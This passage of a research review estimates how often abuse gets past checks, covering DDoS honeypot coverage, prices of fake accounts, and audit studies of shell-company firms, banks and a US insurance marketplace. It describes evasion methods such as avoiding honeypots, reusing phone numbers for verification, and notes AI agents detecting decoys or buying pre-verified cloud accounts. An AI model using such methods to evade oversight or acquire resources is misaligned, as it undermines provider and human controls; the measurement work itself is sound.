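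Two earlier comparisons cited in the review found similarly small overlaps. *DDoS Never Dies?* (Kopp, Dietzel and Hohlfeld, 2021) examined large reflection attacks that crossed a European exchange point between September 2019 and April 2020. A commercial honeypot network recorded only 8.18% of these attacks, but 33% of the addresses attacked. The share of addresses is probably higher because some were attacked repeatedly, and one recorded attack is enough for an address to count.

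*The Far Side of DNS Amplification* (2021) compared DNS attacks recorded at an exchange point with those recorded by honeypots. About 1,100 attacks appeared in both records, which was 4.2% of the exchange point's total and 3.5% of the honeypots' 31,000. From these counts, the two-list formula gives about 740,000 attacks, compared with about 56,000 in either record. This estimate is probably too high. Honeypots record small attacks well, while the exchange point samples its traffic and misses many of them, so *c* may be negative. The formula can overstate coverage when the two sensors are similar and understate it when they are very different.

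### Ten data sets and 28 million targets

The most thorough comparison so far is *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024), a joint project between academics and industry. It draws on ten data sets from two telescopes, honeypot networks, Netscout, Akamai and an exchange point, covering the start of 2019 to mid-2023. The team also read the 24 industry reports mentioned earlier, which came from 22 companies and mostly covered 2022.

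The reports were hard to compare because even the most detailed did not clearly explain how the company identified attacks. Most reported more DDoS attacks overall, but one company reported 9.7% fewer and another a "dramatic" reduction. Five reports described an increase in direct attacks, and none a decrease. Two described an increase in reflection attacks, and three a decrease. The team was most concerned that some companies had picked numbers to make the problem look worse.

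The measured data also showed conflicting trends, even though no company had selected them for marketing. Direct attacks rose over the period in four of the five data sets that covered them and declined slightly in Akamai's. All five main series on reflection attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021. In 2022 three continued to fall and two were roughly flat. In 2023 attacks rose again in every series except the one from the Cambridge honeypots.

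Even sensors of the same type could record different trends. The smaller telescope recorded its highest peaks in the first half of 2022, and UC San Diego's recorded its highest in spring 2023. In smoothed weekly counts of direct attacks, Akamai's numbers tended to fall when the exchange point's rose, with a correlation of −0.45. Someone with access to only one of these records could have described a trend that another contradicted.

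To check whether the sensors at least recorded the same victims, the team counted each internet address attacked on a given day as one target. Two telescopes and two honeypot networks recorded 28,474,161 targets between them. Only 155,663 (0.55%) appeared in all four records.

The 0.55% is not a detection rate, because telescopes record direct attacks and honeypots record reflection attacks. A target could appear in all four only if somebody used both methods against it on the same day. Both types of sensor recorded only 1.57% of targets. Even perfect telescopes and honeypots would share few targets if most attackers chose one method.

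Comparing sensors of the same type gives a better idea of what each one misses. The Cambridge honeypots recorded 57% of AmpPot's targets, and AmpPot recorded 56% of theirs. UC San Diego's telescope recorded 87% of the smaller telescope's targets, but the smaller one recorded only 14% of UC San Diego's. Size explains much of this difference, because UC San Diego's telescope has over 20 times as many addresses and can detect much weaker attacks.

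The honeypot figures show how easily capture-recapture could mislead an analyst. The two-list formula implies that the Cambridge network recorded 57% of all reflection targets and AmpPot recorded 56%, so the two together should have recorded about 81%. A comparison with a set of Netscout alerts suggests much lower coverage. All four academic sensors together recorded 23% of the targets in those alerts, and no single sensor recorded more than 15.2%.

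These alerts include direct attacks, which honeypots cannot record. If half of the alerts concerned reflection attacks, and every match did too, the academic sensors would have recorded 46% of the reflection attacks in the alerts. Coverage could be higher if reflection attacks made up a smaller share of the alerts, but that share would have to be as low as 28% for coverage to reach 81%, even on the generous assumption that every match was a reflection attack.

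Only 2% to 6% of the targets on each academic sensor's list also appeared in Netscout's data. A target missing from that data may still have been real, because the comparison used only about 28% of Netscout's alerts and the alerts tend to leave out small attacks. Among targets that all four academic sensors had recorded, the share was 20%. These targets were thus several times more likely to appear in an unrelated company's records, which is direct evidence against equal catchability.

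An even smaller share of each academic sensor's targets, under 0.25%, appeared in Akamai's data, but the academic sensors had recorded 33% of Akamai's targets. Akamai's service covers only networks whose owners route traffic through it, so most of the academic targets could not have appeared in its data.

The number of sensors can also be a poor guide to the share of attacks they record. *Prefix Visibility Ratio* (2026) makes this point about attacks spread over many addresses in one network. A company may monitor most of its machines and still miss an attack that mainly hits the others. The paper's detection system therefore relies more on traffic measurements for the whole network when it has little data from individual machines, instead of treating missing data as a sign that nothing is wrong.

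Vu and colleagues used honeypots to measure the effect of takedowns. They called the Cambridge data a "partial view" but relied on Quetelet's assumption that the recorded share of attacks stays constant. That share can fall if a large booter drops the honeypots from its list, which looks the same in the data as a fall in attacks. It can also change when researchers add or remove sensors. Thomas and colleagues found that an apparent rise and fall in scanning for internet telephone devices was mostly due to changes in how many of their own sensors were running.

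### Attackers who avoid decoys

Some attackers can tell a honeypot from a real system. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2021) scanned 2.9 billion internet addresses and identified 21,855 honeypots from the outside. These mostly imitated login services, websites and industrial equipment rather than DDoS reflectors. The scan can't show what share of all honeypots it found, because it would have missed any convincing ones. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) cites earlier studies that also identified honeypots from the outside.

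Telescopes can lose traffic in the same way. According to *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026), UC San Diego's telescope is the largest available to researchers, and its addresses are widely known among them. Hiesgen and colleagues suggest that some attackers may avoid forging addresses that belong to known telescopes, which would help explain why the two telescopes' results differed. The 2026 paper looks for such biases by comparing UC San Diego's telescope with a new Dutch one whose addresses are less exposed.

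Attackers can avoid honeypots without recognising them. Researchers limit how much traffic their honeypots send so as not to help with real attacks. This makes the honeypots poor reflectors, so a booter operator who tests servers and keeps only the most powerful will tend to discard them. Nawrocki and colleagues also calculated that an attacker who spread requests thinly over enough servers could stay below the detection thresholds of every honeypot network they examined.

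Honeypot avoidance probably hides skilled attackers most. An attacker who uses every server that a scan finds will appear in almost any honeypot's records, but one who keeps a private list of tested servers may appear in none. The skill that matters is the list maintainer's, so an unskilled customer of a careful booter is hidden too. Skill may matter less when the attacker is an AI agent. In tests for *Honeyval* (2026), agents flagged decoys more often than they flagged real systems, with no clear trend by model capability.

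More honeypots of the same kind won't solve this problem, because an attacker who avoids one is likely to avoid the next. Records that miss different attacks are more useful, such as traffic data or a booter's own database. Researchers can also create attacks themselves, so that they know how many there were. In one experiment that Nawrocki and colleagues cite, researchers ordered DNS attacks on their own servers from booters, and honeypots recorded only about 40% of them.

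### From attacks on decoys to checks on customers

A honeypot records attacks that arrive at a decoy, which is little evidence of how the attacker got past a hosting company's checks, or whether there were any. Reflection attacks usually start from rented machines, according to Thomas and colleagues, so each one suggests that somebody obtained a server. But an attacker can use the same server repeatedly. The leaked Vdos logs list 896,000 attacks in about a year, and the number of rentals behind them could have been much smaller. Some of the servers may also have come from hosts that knowingly accept criminals, in which case the attacker had no check to evade.

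Honeypots are even less informative about banks, because the attack traffic looks the same whether a booter's customers pay by card, through PayPal or in cryptocurrency. Like crime records, honeypots miss anyone, human or AI agent, who rents a server under a false name and attacks nobody.

The two-list method could still be useful at a chokepoint if the provider applied it to its own accounts. In the earlier example, a provider blocked 98,000 attempts and later detected 1,000 passes. If its fraud team found 700 of the abusive accounts, outsiders reported 500, and 200 were on both lists, the formula would give 700 × 500 / 200, or 1,750 passes. The detection probability would then be 57% and porosity 1.8%.

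If careful customers escape both the fraud team and complaints, the true number of passes is higher than 1,750. The estimate could also be too high, because an account that the fraud team closes on its first day may never draw a complaint, shrinking the overlap between the lists and inflating the estimate. The provider could check for this by comparing only accounts that had stayed open for, say, a month before either list included them, but the result would leave out the abusers the provider catches fastest.

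## Prices on criminal markets

People who sell fake accounts in bulk pay for failed applications as well as successful ones. The price of a working account therefore depends partly on how often sellers get past the check, including the times when the provider noticed nothing. Researchers can collect these prices without help from victims, police or the provider.

### The break-even bound

Suppose each attempt to open an account costs the seller *c*, a share *p* of attempts succeed, and a working account sells for *P*. On average the seller needs 1/*p* attempts per account, which cost *c*/*p*. A seller who at least breaks even must have *P* ≥ *c*/*p*, and therefore

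*p* ≥ *c*/*P*.

If an attempt costs $0.10 and a working account sells for $0.50, porosity must be at least 20%, because the seller can afford only five attempts per sale. It could be much higher. A seller who spends an average of $0.25 on each working account succeeds 40% of the time. Competition between sellers should push the price down towards the cost of producing an account, bringing the bound closer to the true porosity.

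This calculation needs neither the number of blocked attempts nor the detection probability *d*, which outsiders usually lack. But it does need an accurate cost per attempt and the price of an account that really works. Most of the ways it can go wrong make the bound too high:

| Complication in the $0.10 and $0.50 example | Corrected minimum porosity |
|---|---|
| The seller uses stolen inputs, so an attempt really costs $0.01 | 2% |
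| The seller pays $0.08 of the $0.10 only if the attempt succeeds | 4.8% |
| Half the accounts sold are fakes that never worked | 10% |
| The seller sells every account to two buyers | 10% |
| Half the accounts die within a week of sale | 20% for opening an account, 10% for one that lasts a week |

Stolen inputs are common in this trade. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA services use of infected Android phones reveals flaws in SMS* describes sellers who received verification codes on other people's infected phones. An analyst who assumed these sellers had bought SIM cards would greatly overestimate *c*. Leaving out a real cost, such as the seller's own time, makes the estimate of *c* too low, and the resulting bound is correct but lower than it could be.

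### Risk as part of the price

The best-developed theory of illegal prices concerns drugs. In 1986 the economist Peter Reuter and the policy analyst Mark Kleiman argued that dealers pass on the costs of enforcement to users. These costs include the extra pay dealers expect for risking prison or violence, much as miners and deep-sea divers expect extra pay for dangerous work. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) give an example in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*. If police seize a third of all drugs, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and the price has to cover the extra half kilogram. This is the break-even calculation with a porosity of two thirds.

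Seizures were a fairly small part of the price of cocaine. Caulkins and Reuter attribute 8% to 11% of its retail cost in 1990 to the loss of drugs and other assets, compared with 24% to compensation for the risk of prison and 33% for the risk of violence. Money laundering fees, the item closest to the price of getting past a payment check, made up 2% to 4%.

If sellers of fake accounts also want some amount *r* per sale for the risk they take, the bound rises from *c*/*P* to *c*/(*P* − *r*), so *c*/*P* is still a valid minimum. Ignoring risk can mislead anyone interpreting a price rise, however, because sellers may charge more either when a check starts to reject more applications or when they become more afraid of arrest.

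Drug prices have also moved in ways the theory did not predict. Caulkins and Reuter think an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. They still think the theory works on average in the long run, but that markets can take years to settle, especially while a drug is spreading. In their view, prohibition with modest enforcement keeps a drug's price far above that of a legal product, while further enforcement in an established market raises it little. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, likewise found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest or seizure raises prices, although the available studies were few and had serious problems.

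The price of cocaine fell even though the police had not relaxed enforcement. Sellers of fake accounts can also become more efficient while checks get stricter, so a fall in their prices does not by itself show that the checks have weakened.

### Prices that investigators pay

Much of the research on American drug prices uses STRIDE, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) database that includes purchases by undercover agents and informants. Horowitz objected in *Should the DEA's STRIDE Data Be Used for Economic Analyses of Markets* that these records "are not a random sample of an identifiable population". Agents buy drugs to build cases, so the prices they pay depend partly on whom they are investigating.

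In a 2001 analysis, Horowitz compared the prices the DEA and the city police had paid for crack cocaine in Washington, DC. The prices differed in both level and trend, so the two sets of purchases couldn't both represent the city's market.

Arkes, Pacula and colleagues (2008), in *Why the DEA STRIDE Data are Still Useful for Understanding Drug Markets*, replied to Horowitz that the DEA and the city police had bought at different points in the supply chain. Horowitz had compared prices for one gram. About 85% of the city police's purchases were of one gram or less, compared with about 11% of the DEA's. When Arkes and colleagues analysed purchases above and below five grams separately, the differences between the agencies were no longer statistically significant. Above five grams, the correlation between the two price series was 0.89.

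The reply is convincing about large purchases but less so about small ones. The DEA had made only 217 purchases of five grams or less, so the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the DEA's estimated prices in this group were still higher. Arkes and colleagues also accept that STRIDE is a convenience sample. Still, their comparison shows that some apparent disagreements between price records disappear when analysts compare similar goods in similar quantities. Quantity matters for accounts too, because a seller may charge much less per account for an order of 100,000 than for ten.

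### Markets full of cheats

Another problem with advertised prices is that the seller may have nothing to sell. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio, who also wrote the critique of cybercrime surveys, examined claims about chat channels where criminals advertised stolen card numbers and bank logins. The security company Symantec had found card numbers offered for $0.50 to $12, even when the card had thousands of dollars of credit available. Herley and Florêncio wondered why anyone would sell something worth $2,000 for 50 cents.

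Their explanation was that these channels were full of "rippers", who take the buyer's money and deliver nothing. Buyers can't tell a ripper from an honest seller, so they will pay only what an average offer is worth. At that price many honest sellers leave, which makes the average offer even worse. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars.

In one of their examples, a buyer pays $3.50 for a card number that would yield $35 if it were genuine, and wants to double the money spent. That price makes sense only if 80% of the numbers are worthless, so the buyer spends an average of $17.50 for each genuine number, five times the asking price. If sellers of fake accounts cheated at the same rate, an analyst who used asking prices in the break-even formula would overestimate the minimum porosity fivefold.

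Averaging the advertised prices adds to the problem, because overpriced goods that never sell still raise the average. Herley and Florêncio also argued that criminals with good contacts trade among themselves to avoid rippers. If so, the open channels would mostly offer goods that are easy to steal but hard to turn into money, and their prices would be a poor guide to what more capable criminals can get.

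None of the reviewed studies had observed a completed sale. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by buying and testing the goods, as several teams have since done with accounts.

### Twitter accounts before and after a purge

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Kurt Thomas (not the Thomas of the honeypot study), McCoy and colleagues bought Twitter accounts with Twitter's permission between June 2012 and April 2013. They placed 144 orders with 27 merchants. Of those orders, 140 succeeded, yielding 121,027 different accounts. Prices ranged from $0.01 to $0.20 per account, with a median of $0.04, and individual merchants rarely changed their prices.

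There was some cheating, but far less than 80%. Eight merchants tried to sell the researchers a total of 3,317 duplicates, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. Merchants also resold about 6% of the accounts to other buyers. These figures may make the market look more reliable than it was, because the researchers placed a test order with each merchant and considered account quality when deciding whether to buy again. The longest price series therefore come from merchants who had passed an earlier test, which is a form of survivorship bias.

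The researchers used Twitter's data to measure how well one check worked. When several registrations came from the same internet address, Twitter required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The accounts for sale had all been registered successfully, so to count failures as well, the researchers looked up every registration attempt in the previous year from the addresses that merchants had used. Of the attempts that faced a CAPTCHA, 92% failed.

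The accounts sold for about four cents even though the check had a porosity of only about 8%, because failed attempts cost the merchants almost nothing. In a price list that Kurt Thomas and others compiled a year later, human CAPTCHA solving cost $0.70 per 1,000. With that as the cost of an attempt and $0.04 as the price, the break-even formula gives a minimum porosity of 1.8%, which is correct but not very useful. The merchants' low success rate suggests that many used software, which would make each attempt even cheaper and the minimum even lower.

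A different choice of cost gives a bound that is too high. One shop, buyaccs.com, sold email addresses for $5 per 1,000 and Twitter accounts for $20 per 1,000. If every attempt used up an email address, porosity would have to be at least 25%. But merchants had solved a CAPTCHA for 35% of the accounts the researchers bought. For every 100 accounts, those 35 would take about 438 attempts at a success rate of 8%, and the other 65 would take at least 65 attempts, so overall porosity was probably no more than about 20%. The most likely explanation is that merchants could reuse an email address after failing a CAPTCHA.

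The purchases also provided an unusual estimate of how often fraudulent accounts are detected. The researchers left the accounts unused, and Twitter eventually suspended 8% of them, excluding those that merchants had resold. It suspended 57% of the accounts from sellers on the freelance site Fiverr, who took few precautions, but only 5% of those from web shops. In the earlier example of 98,000 blocked attempts and 1,000 detected passes, a detection probability of 8% would give a porosity of 11.3%. Accounts that send spam are easier to notice, so 8% would be too low for them.

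Thomas and colleagues then used patterns in the merchants' account names and registrations to find several million more fake accounts. Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts these merchants had registered. Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered 14,067 accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks, and 90% were suspended on arrival. Two weeks later, they ordered 6,879 more, of which 54% were suspended on arrival.

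Asking prices barely changed, but a buyer paying $0.04 per account was now spending about $0.40 for each one that worked. Two weeks later, the price per working account was still about $0.09. Drug researchers adjust prices for purity in the same way. If a gram of powder costs $100 and is half cocaine, the cocaine costs $200 per pure gram. At least one shop stopped selling Twitter accounts for a while, so it had no price to adjust during that time.

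The purge mainly destroyed merchants' stock of unsold accounts. Merchants had typically registered accounts about a month before selling them, and had kept some for most of a year. They recovered quickly, which suggests that opening new accounts had not become much harder.

### Phone-verified Google accounts

Some providers make new users enter a code sent to a phone number. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues studied how this check affected the market for Google accounts (*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, slides for a 2014 conference paper). They tracked the public prices of 14 merchants and bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them. All the accounts worked on arrival, but Google disabled 68% within a month.

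Prices ranged from $85 to $500 per 1,000 accounts. At the average survival rate, the cheapest accounts would cost about $0.27 for each one that lasted a month. In the study, better accounts cost more, so a single average price would be misleading.

The cheapest account cost $0.085, less than half of the about $0.20 that buyers paid per text message on a marketplace for verification codes. At those prices, the break-even formula would give a minimum porosity of 235%. Porosity cannot exceed 100%, so some sellers must have had a cheaper source of phone numbers or reused them.

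A free internet phone service gave a new number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. With that number, a merchant could claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice and register five Google accounts with each, so one CAPTCHA was enough for 25 accounts. Between October and January, accounts registered this way made up 60% to 80% of all the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

During the same period, prices at the cheap end of the market fell by 30% to 40%, while prices above $150 per 1,000 accounts stayed stable. In January, Google blocked internet phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA, and limited other internet phone numbers and some Indian and Indonesian mobile numbers to one account each. Prices then returned to their earlier level. Of another 2,478 accounts the researchers bought in April, 12% used numbers from Bandwidth.com, the carrier behind much of the abuse,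 down from 80%.

This is good evidence that a price change can reveal a weakness in a check. The price fell and rose again at the right times, and Google's data on phone carriers pointed to the cause. Thomas and colleagues recommend monitoring prices for early signs that defences are failing. But a provider that looked only at the average price of all accounts might have missed this change, because the prices of the more expensive accounts hardly changed.

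The Google study is weaker evidence about CAPTCHAs. It found that people who registered abusive accounts solved CAPTCHAs correctly 96% of the time, compared with 8% at Twitter. The Google figure appears to come only from accounts that merchants opened, so it would leave out anyone who failed and gave up. The merchants may also have paid human solvers more often, as the researchers believed.

### A daily index of fake verifications

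The largest collection of prices covers only the phone check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which records each day what vendors charge to receive a verification text for somebody else's account. The index covers more than 500 online platforms and almost every country.

According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and examined the ten largest. It chose those with freely available data on price and stock and kept others for later use, including some that seemed to be resellers. The average price gives more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock.

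The average for the year to July 2025 varied enormously by country, as the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports:

| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. In the formula, this mostly means a higher *c*, so the price gap does not show that platforms' checks are about 50 times easier to get past in Britain than in Japan. The identification rules still make abuse more expensive, but the check that matters may be the phone shop's rather than the platform's.

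Comparing platforms within a country removes some of this difference. The Jerusalem Post reports that an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, suggested stricter vetting might explain why messaging apps cost more. Buyers of WhatsApp accounts also often need a local number because other users can see it, whereas an account on X can come from anywhere. That would raise demand for particular numbers even if both companies' checks were equally easy to pass.

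The formula is especially unreliable for the less popular platforms. A vendor can use one SIM card on hundreds of them. According to the Cambridge team, vendors cover the cost of the card with sales for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the rest. A verification for a small shopping site therefore costs them almost nothing to provide, so its price can be very low whatever the site's porosity.

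COTSI records asking prices, so it is open to Herley and Florêncio's objection. When the team tested a few vendors, verifying fake American Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If both charged the same and gave no refunds, a working verification from the first would cost more than four times as much. A vendor may have millions of numbers in stock because they are bad and nobody wants them, so giving more weight to large stocks could make this problem worse.

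### Price levels and price changes

A price level can give a minimum porosity if the analyst knows what an attempt costs. A price change can be informative even when the cost is unknown, provided it stays the same. If sellers' costs, risks and profit margins don't change and the price doubles, porosity has halved. In practice something else often changes too:

| Event | Change in asking price | What else happened |
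|---|---|---|
| Merchants found free phone numbers for Google accounts | Fell 30% to 40% | Each attempt became cheaper |
| Google restricted those numbers | Returned to earlier level | Merchants turned to other carriers |
| Twitter disabled merchants' accounts | Little change | 90% of new purchases were dead on arrival |
| National elections approached | Rose 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp | Demand probably rose |
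| US cocaine enforcement tightened, 1985 to 2005 | Fell by about 75% | The market expanded, then shrank |

The election figures come from the Cambridge team's study of the 30 days before 61 national elections. The study found no similar link for platforms such as Facebook, where buyers can use accounts registered abroad. This makes demand for local numbers a more likely explanation than a sudden tightening of checks.

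Because costs also changed, the 30% to 40% fall in the price of Google accounts can't be converted directly into a change in porosity. If costs had stayed the same, the fall would imply that porosity had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The cause hardly mattered to Google, since abusers could get accounts more cheaply either way. Prices are generally better evidence of what it costs to get past a check than of how often attempts succeed, and the cost may be more useful to a provider trying to make abuse unprofitable.

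Whether a higher price would reduce abuse depends on how much the price matters to the buyer. Caulkins and Reuter consider a case where interdiction raises the price of heroin at the US border from $50,000 to $75,000 per kilogram. If dealers passed on only the extra $25,000, a retail price of $500,000 would rise by 5%, but if every dealer added a percentage markup, it would rise by 50%. They consider it an open question which would happen. For Twitter spam, the smaller effect seems more plausible. The 27 merchants earned an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 a year from Twitter accounts, while the spam and fake antivirus businesses that used such accounts made tens of millions. Doubling the four-cent price of an account would have cost those businesses little.

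### Cloud, bank and exchange accounts

COTSI includes Amazon Web Services, online banks and crypto exchanges, which makes it the closest thing to a public price series for getting past compute and payment checks. But it covers only the price of text-message verification. A customer may also have to provide a working payment card or pass an identity check, and a cheap verification code does not show how hard those steps are.

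Sellers offer complete accounts. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account shops by the security company DomainTools, found Amazon Web Services accounts for sale, Google advertising accounts for roughly €5 to €300, and Chinese TikTok accounts that had already passed a real-name check. These are asking prices from a single point in time, and the shops may be cheating their customers. Commsrisk, a trade publication, reports that scammers pay far more for identity-verified internet phone accounts than it would cost them to open accounts in their own names, but it gives no figures. Nobody seems to have published a tested price series for identity-verified exchange accounts.

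Even with such a series, the break-even bound might not be very informative. A seller could pay real people to apply in their own names and hand over the accounts. If the seller paid them $50 per application and sold each account for $100, porosity would have to be at least 50% for the seller to break even. If the seller paid only for successful applications, failures would cost nothing, so the bound would disappear. In both cases the price would partly reflect how little people will accept for the use of their identity.

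Prices confirmed by test purchases would still help researchers judge what an AI agent could do, because an agent with some money might buy an account from somebody who had already passed the check. The cost of keeping access would depend on how long such accounts last. Researchers could measure this by buying the same type of cloud or exchange account every month and recording its price, whether it worked on delivery and whether it still worked 30 days later.

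## Test purchases, undercover applications and random audits

A researcher who buys an account can check whether it works, but usually can't see how many of the seller's applications failed. A team that applies directly knows how many attempts it made. If it makes 500 applications and 60 succeed, porosity for that kind of applicant is 12%. The 60 include any passes the provider never noticed, so the calculation doesn't need the detection probability *d*.

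The team can also randomly assign each provider a suspicious or a harmless request, so that a large difference in the results must come from the request rather than the provider. The harmless requests matter because low porosity alone doesn't show that a provider screens well, since a provider that turned everybody away would have a porosity of zero.

### Requests for anonymous companies

The best-known experiment of this kind tested firms that sell shell companies, which can own property and hold bank accounts but do no real business. Investigators who trace dirty money to a shell company often can't find the person behind it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore requires countries to make sure the authorities can identify the real owner. In practice, that mostly depends on whether the firm that forms the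 company asks its customer for proof of identity.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, report on 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. The team posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company and asked which identity documents the firm would need. 48% of the replies contained no request for proper identification (a certified copy of a government photo ID), and 22% contained no request for any identification.

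Many firms never replied, so the rate depends on how non-replies are counted. In the international sample, 49% of emails got no answer, compared with 77% in a separate sample of American firms.

| Sample | No ID required, share of all emails | No ID required, share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| International | 8.4% | 16.5% |
| United States | 9.2% | 41.5% |

Most of the firms' silence had nothing to do with risk. When the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business and helping customers, more than nine in ten didn't answer that either. The share of replies is therefore a better measure of how firms treat the customers they deal with than the lower figures, which count silence as refusal. A criminal would care more about the lower figures, which imply that it takes an average of 11 or 12 emails to get an offer of an anonymous company.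 Emails cost almost nothing, so even a much lower rate would hardly hinder a criminal.

FATF guidelines tell firms to look harder at riskier customers. The low-risk consultants in the experiment came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. The corruption-risk ones came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, and the terrorism-risk ones worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and came from countries associated with terrorism. The international results were:

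| | Low risk | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 1,118 | 429 | 425 |
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Asked for certified ID | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Asked for weaker proof | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

Firms offered anonymous companies to the corruption-risk customers about as often as to the low-risk ones. The terrorism profile reduced such offers by more than a third, and by about half in the American sample. Even so, a terrorist financier would have needed to send only 17 to 19 emails, on average, to get an offer.

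Findley and colleagues also say that the firms that replied to corruption-risk customers were less likely to demand certified ID, but their table gives little support for this. Among firms that replied, 33% asked corruption-risk customers for certified ID, compared with 34% for low-risk customers. The share of all contacted firms that asked for it dropped from 18.9% to 15.2% almost entirely because fewer firms replied to corruption-risk customers. Firms didn't relax their checks for riskier customers, but there is no sign that they tightened them.

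The differences between countries were larger and in an unexpected direction. Firms in tax havens offered an anonymous company in response to about one email in 25, compared with one in 12 in developing countries and one in 8 in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues), a related study of 1,639 firms, also found rich countries less compliant than developing ones. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014), a blog post about the experiment, reports that a country's official FATF rating had almost no relationship to how its firms behaved. Estimates of porosity based on the rules on paper would have ranked these countries badly.

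The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Offers that required no ID rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10% (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). The researchers had searched more thoroughly for firms the second time, and the industry had changed, so the increase may not mean that the same firms had become laxer. But governments had spent the decade tightening the rules on company ownership, and the researchers found no sign of improvement.

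### Corporate bank accounts

A shell company is of limited use to a money launderer without a bank account, so the researchers next tested banks for *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021). Because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, they set up real companies in places with different reputations and made only true statements about them, though they didn't mention that the inquiries were part of a study. They contacted about 5,000 banks three times each, three months apart so that the banks would be less likely to notice. They also sent about 7,000 inquiries to intermediaries that help companies open accounts.

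The team varied three things at random: where the company was registered, what the email said about the rules or about secrecy, and whether the business had handled more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. They also asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk.

The 15,563 approaches to banks produced 3,532 replies. Banks were more likely to ignore or refuse a company linked to Pakistan, which the study used to represent terrorism risk, or one whose owner insisted on secrecy. Most of the other profiles and the amount of money made little difference. When banks did react to risk, they turned the customer away instead of asking for more documents. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the published version, concludes that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies, and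 suggests that they were following fixed routines.

Such differences are harder to detect when many banks don't reply. Suppose 10% of the banks that answer foreign emails would open an account for a low-risk company without identifying its owner, and 5% would do so for a high-risk one. If 77% of all banks never reply to anyone, the rates across all approaches would be 2.3% and 1.2%. A check that halved the risk would therefore lower the overall rate by only about one percentage point. The experiment was large enough to detect some effects of this size, but "little difference" across all approaches doesn't rule out a larger one among the banks that reply.

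The banks' overall non-compliance rate is less clear. The 2021 draft mainly compares profiles and gives no overall rate. Findley and colleagues report a combined rate for the bank inquiries and the second round of company requests, which is 4% in the text but 7.3% in a table. The rate also depends on how non-compliance is defined. A bank that identifies only an employee doesn't know whose money it is holding, and about a third of the responses that asked for identity documents didn't specify that they had to be the owner's.

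### Government tests with fictitious applicants

Government investigators can go further than academics and submit complete applications in invented names. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tested the federal marketplace for subsidised health insurance this way for years. The marketplace has to check that applicants are who they claim to be, although it isn't a compute or payment service.

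GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the health insurance marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants that investigators submitted in October 2024. For the 2025 plan year, investigators submitted 20. The Washington Times reports that the marketplace initially approved 19 and later cancelled cover for one. The other 18 still had cover in September 2025, and the government was paying insurers more than $10,000 a month for them. GAO describes these results as preliminary but broadly consistent with its tests for 2014 to 2016.

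In the tests, porosity was 95% at the application stage and 90% after several months. GAO warns against applying such figures to real enrolments. They don't mean that 90% of enrolments are fraudulent, because fake applications may be rare.

GAO also searched the marketplace's records for warning signs. It found nearly 68,000 Social Security numbers used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised cover in 2024. That is far more cases than the 20 test applications, but some could be typing errors, and nobody knows how many frauds left no such trace. Officials told GAO they allow several enrolments under one number so that an identity theft victim can still get insurance. A stricter check would let less fraud through, but it would also turn away some people with a right to cover.

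### The arithmetic of small tests

Small tests can't establish that a check almost never works, or that it almost always does. If a provider refuses a share *r* of applications, the chance that it refuses none of *n* independent applications is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest refusal rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 20 attempts and no refusals, *r* is 13.9%, so the provider might still refuse about one application in seven.

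| Attempts, all with the same result | Highest plausible rate of the opposite result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

GAO's four approvals out of four in 2024 are consistent with a refusal rate of just over half. Its 19 approvals out of 20 are more informative, with a 95% confidence interval for the approval rate of roughly 75% to 99.9%. That interval accounts only for chance variation, not for the possibility that GAO's invented applicants were unlike those real fraudsters use.

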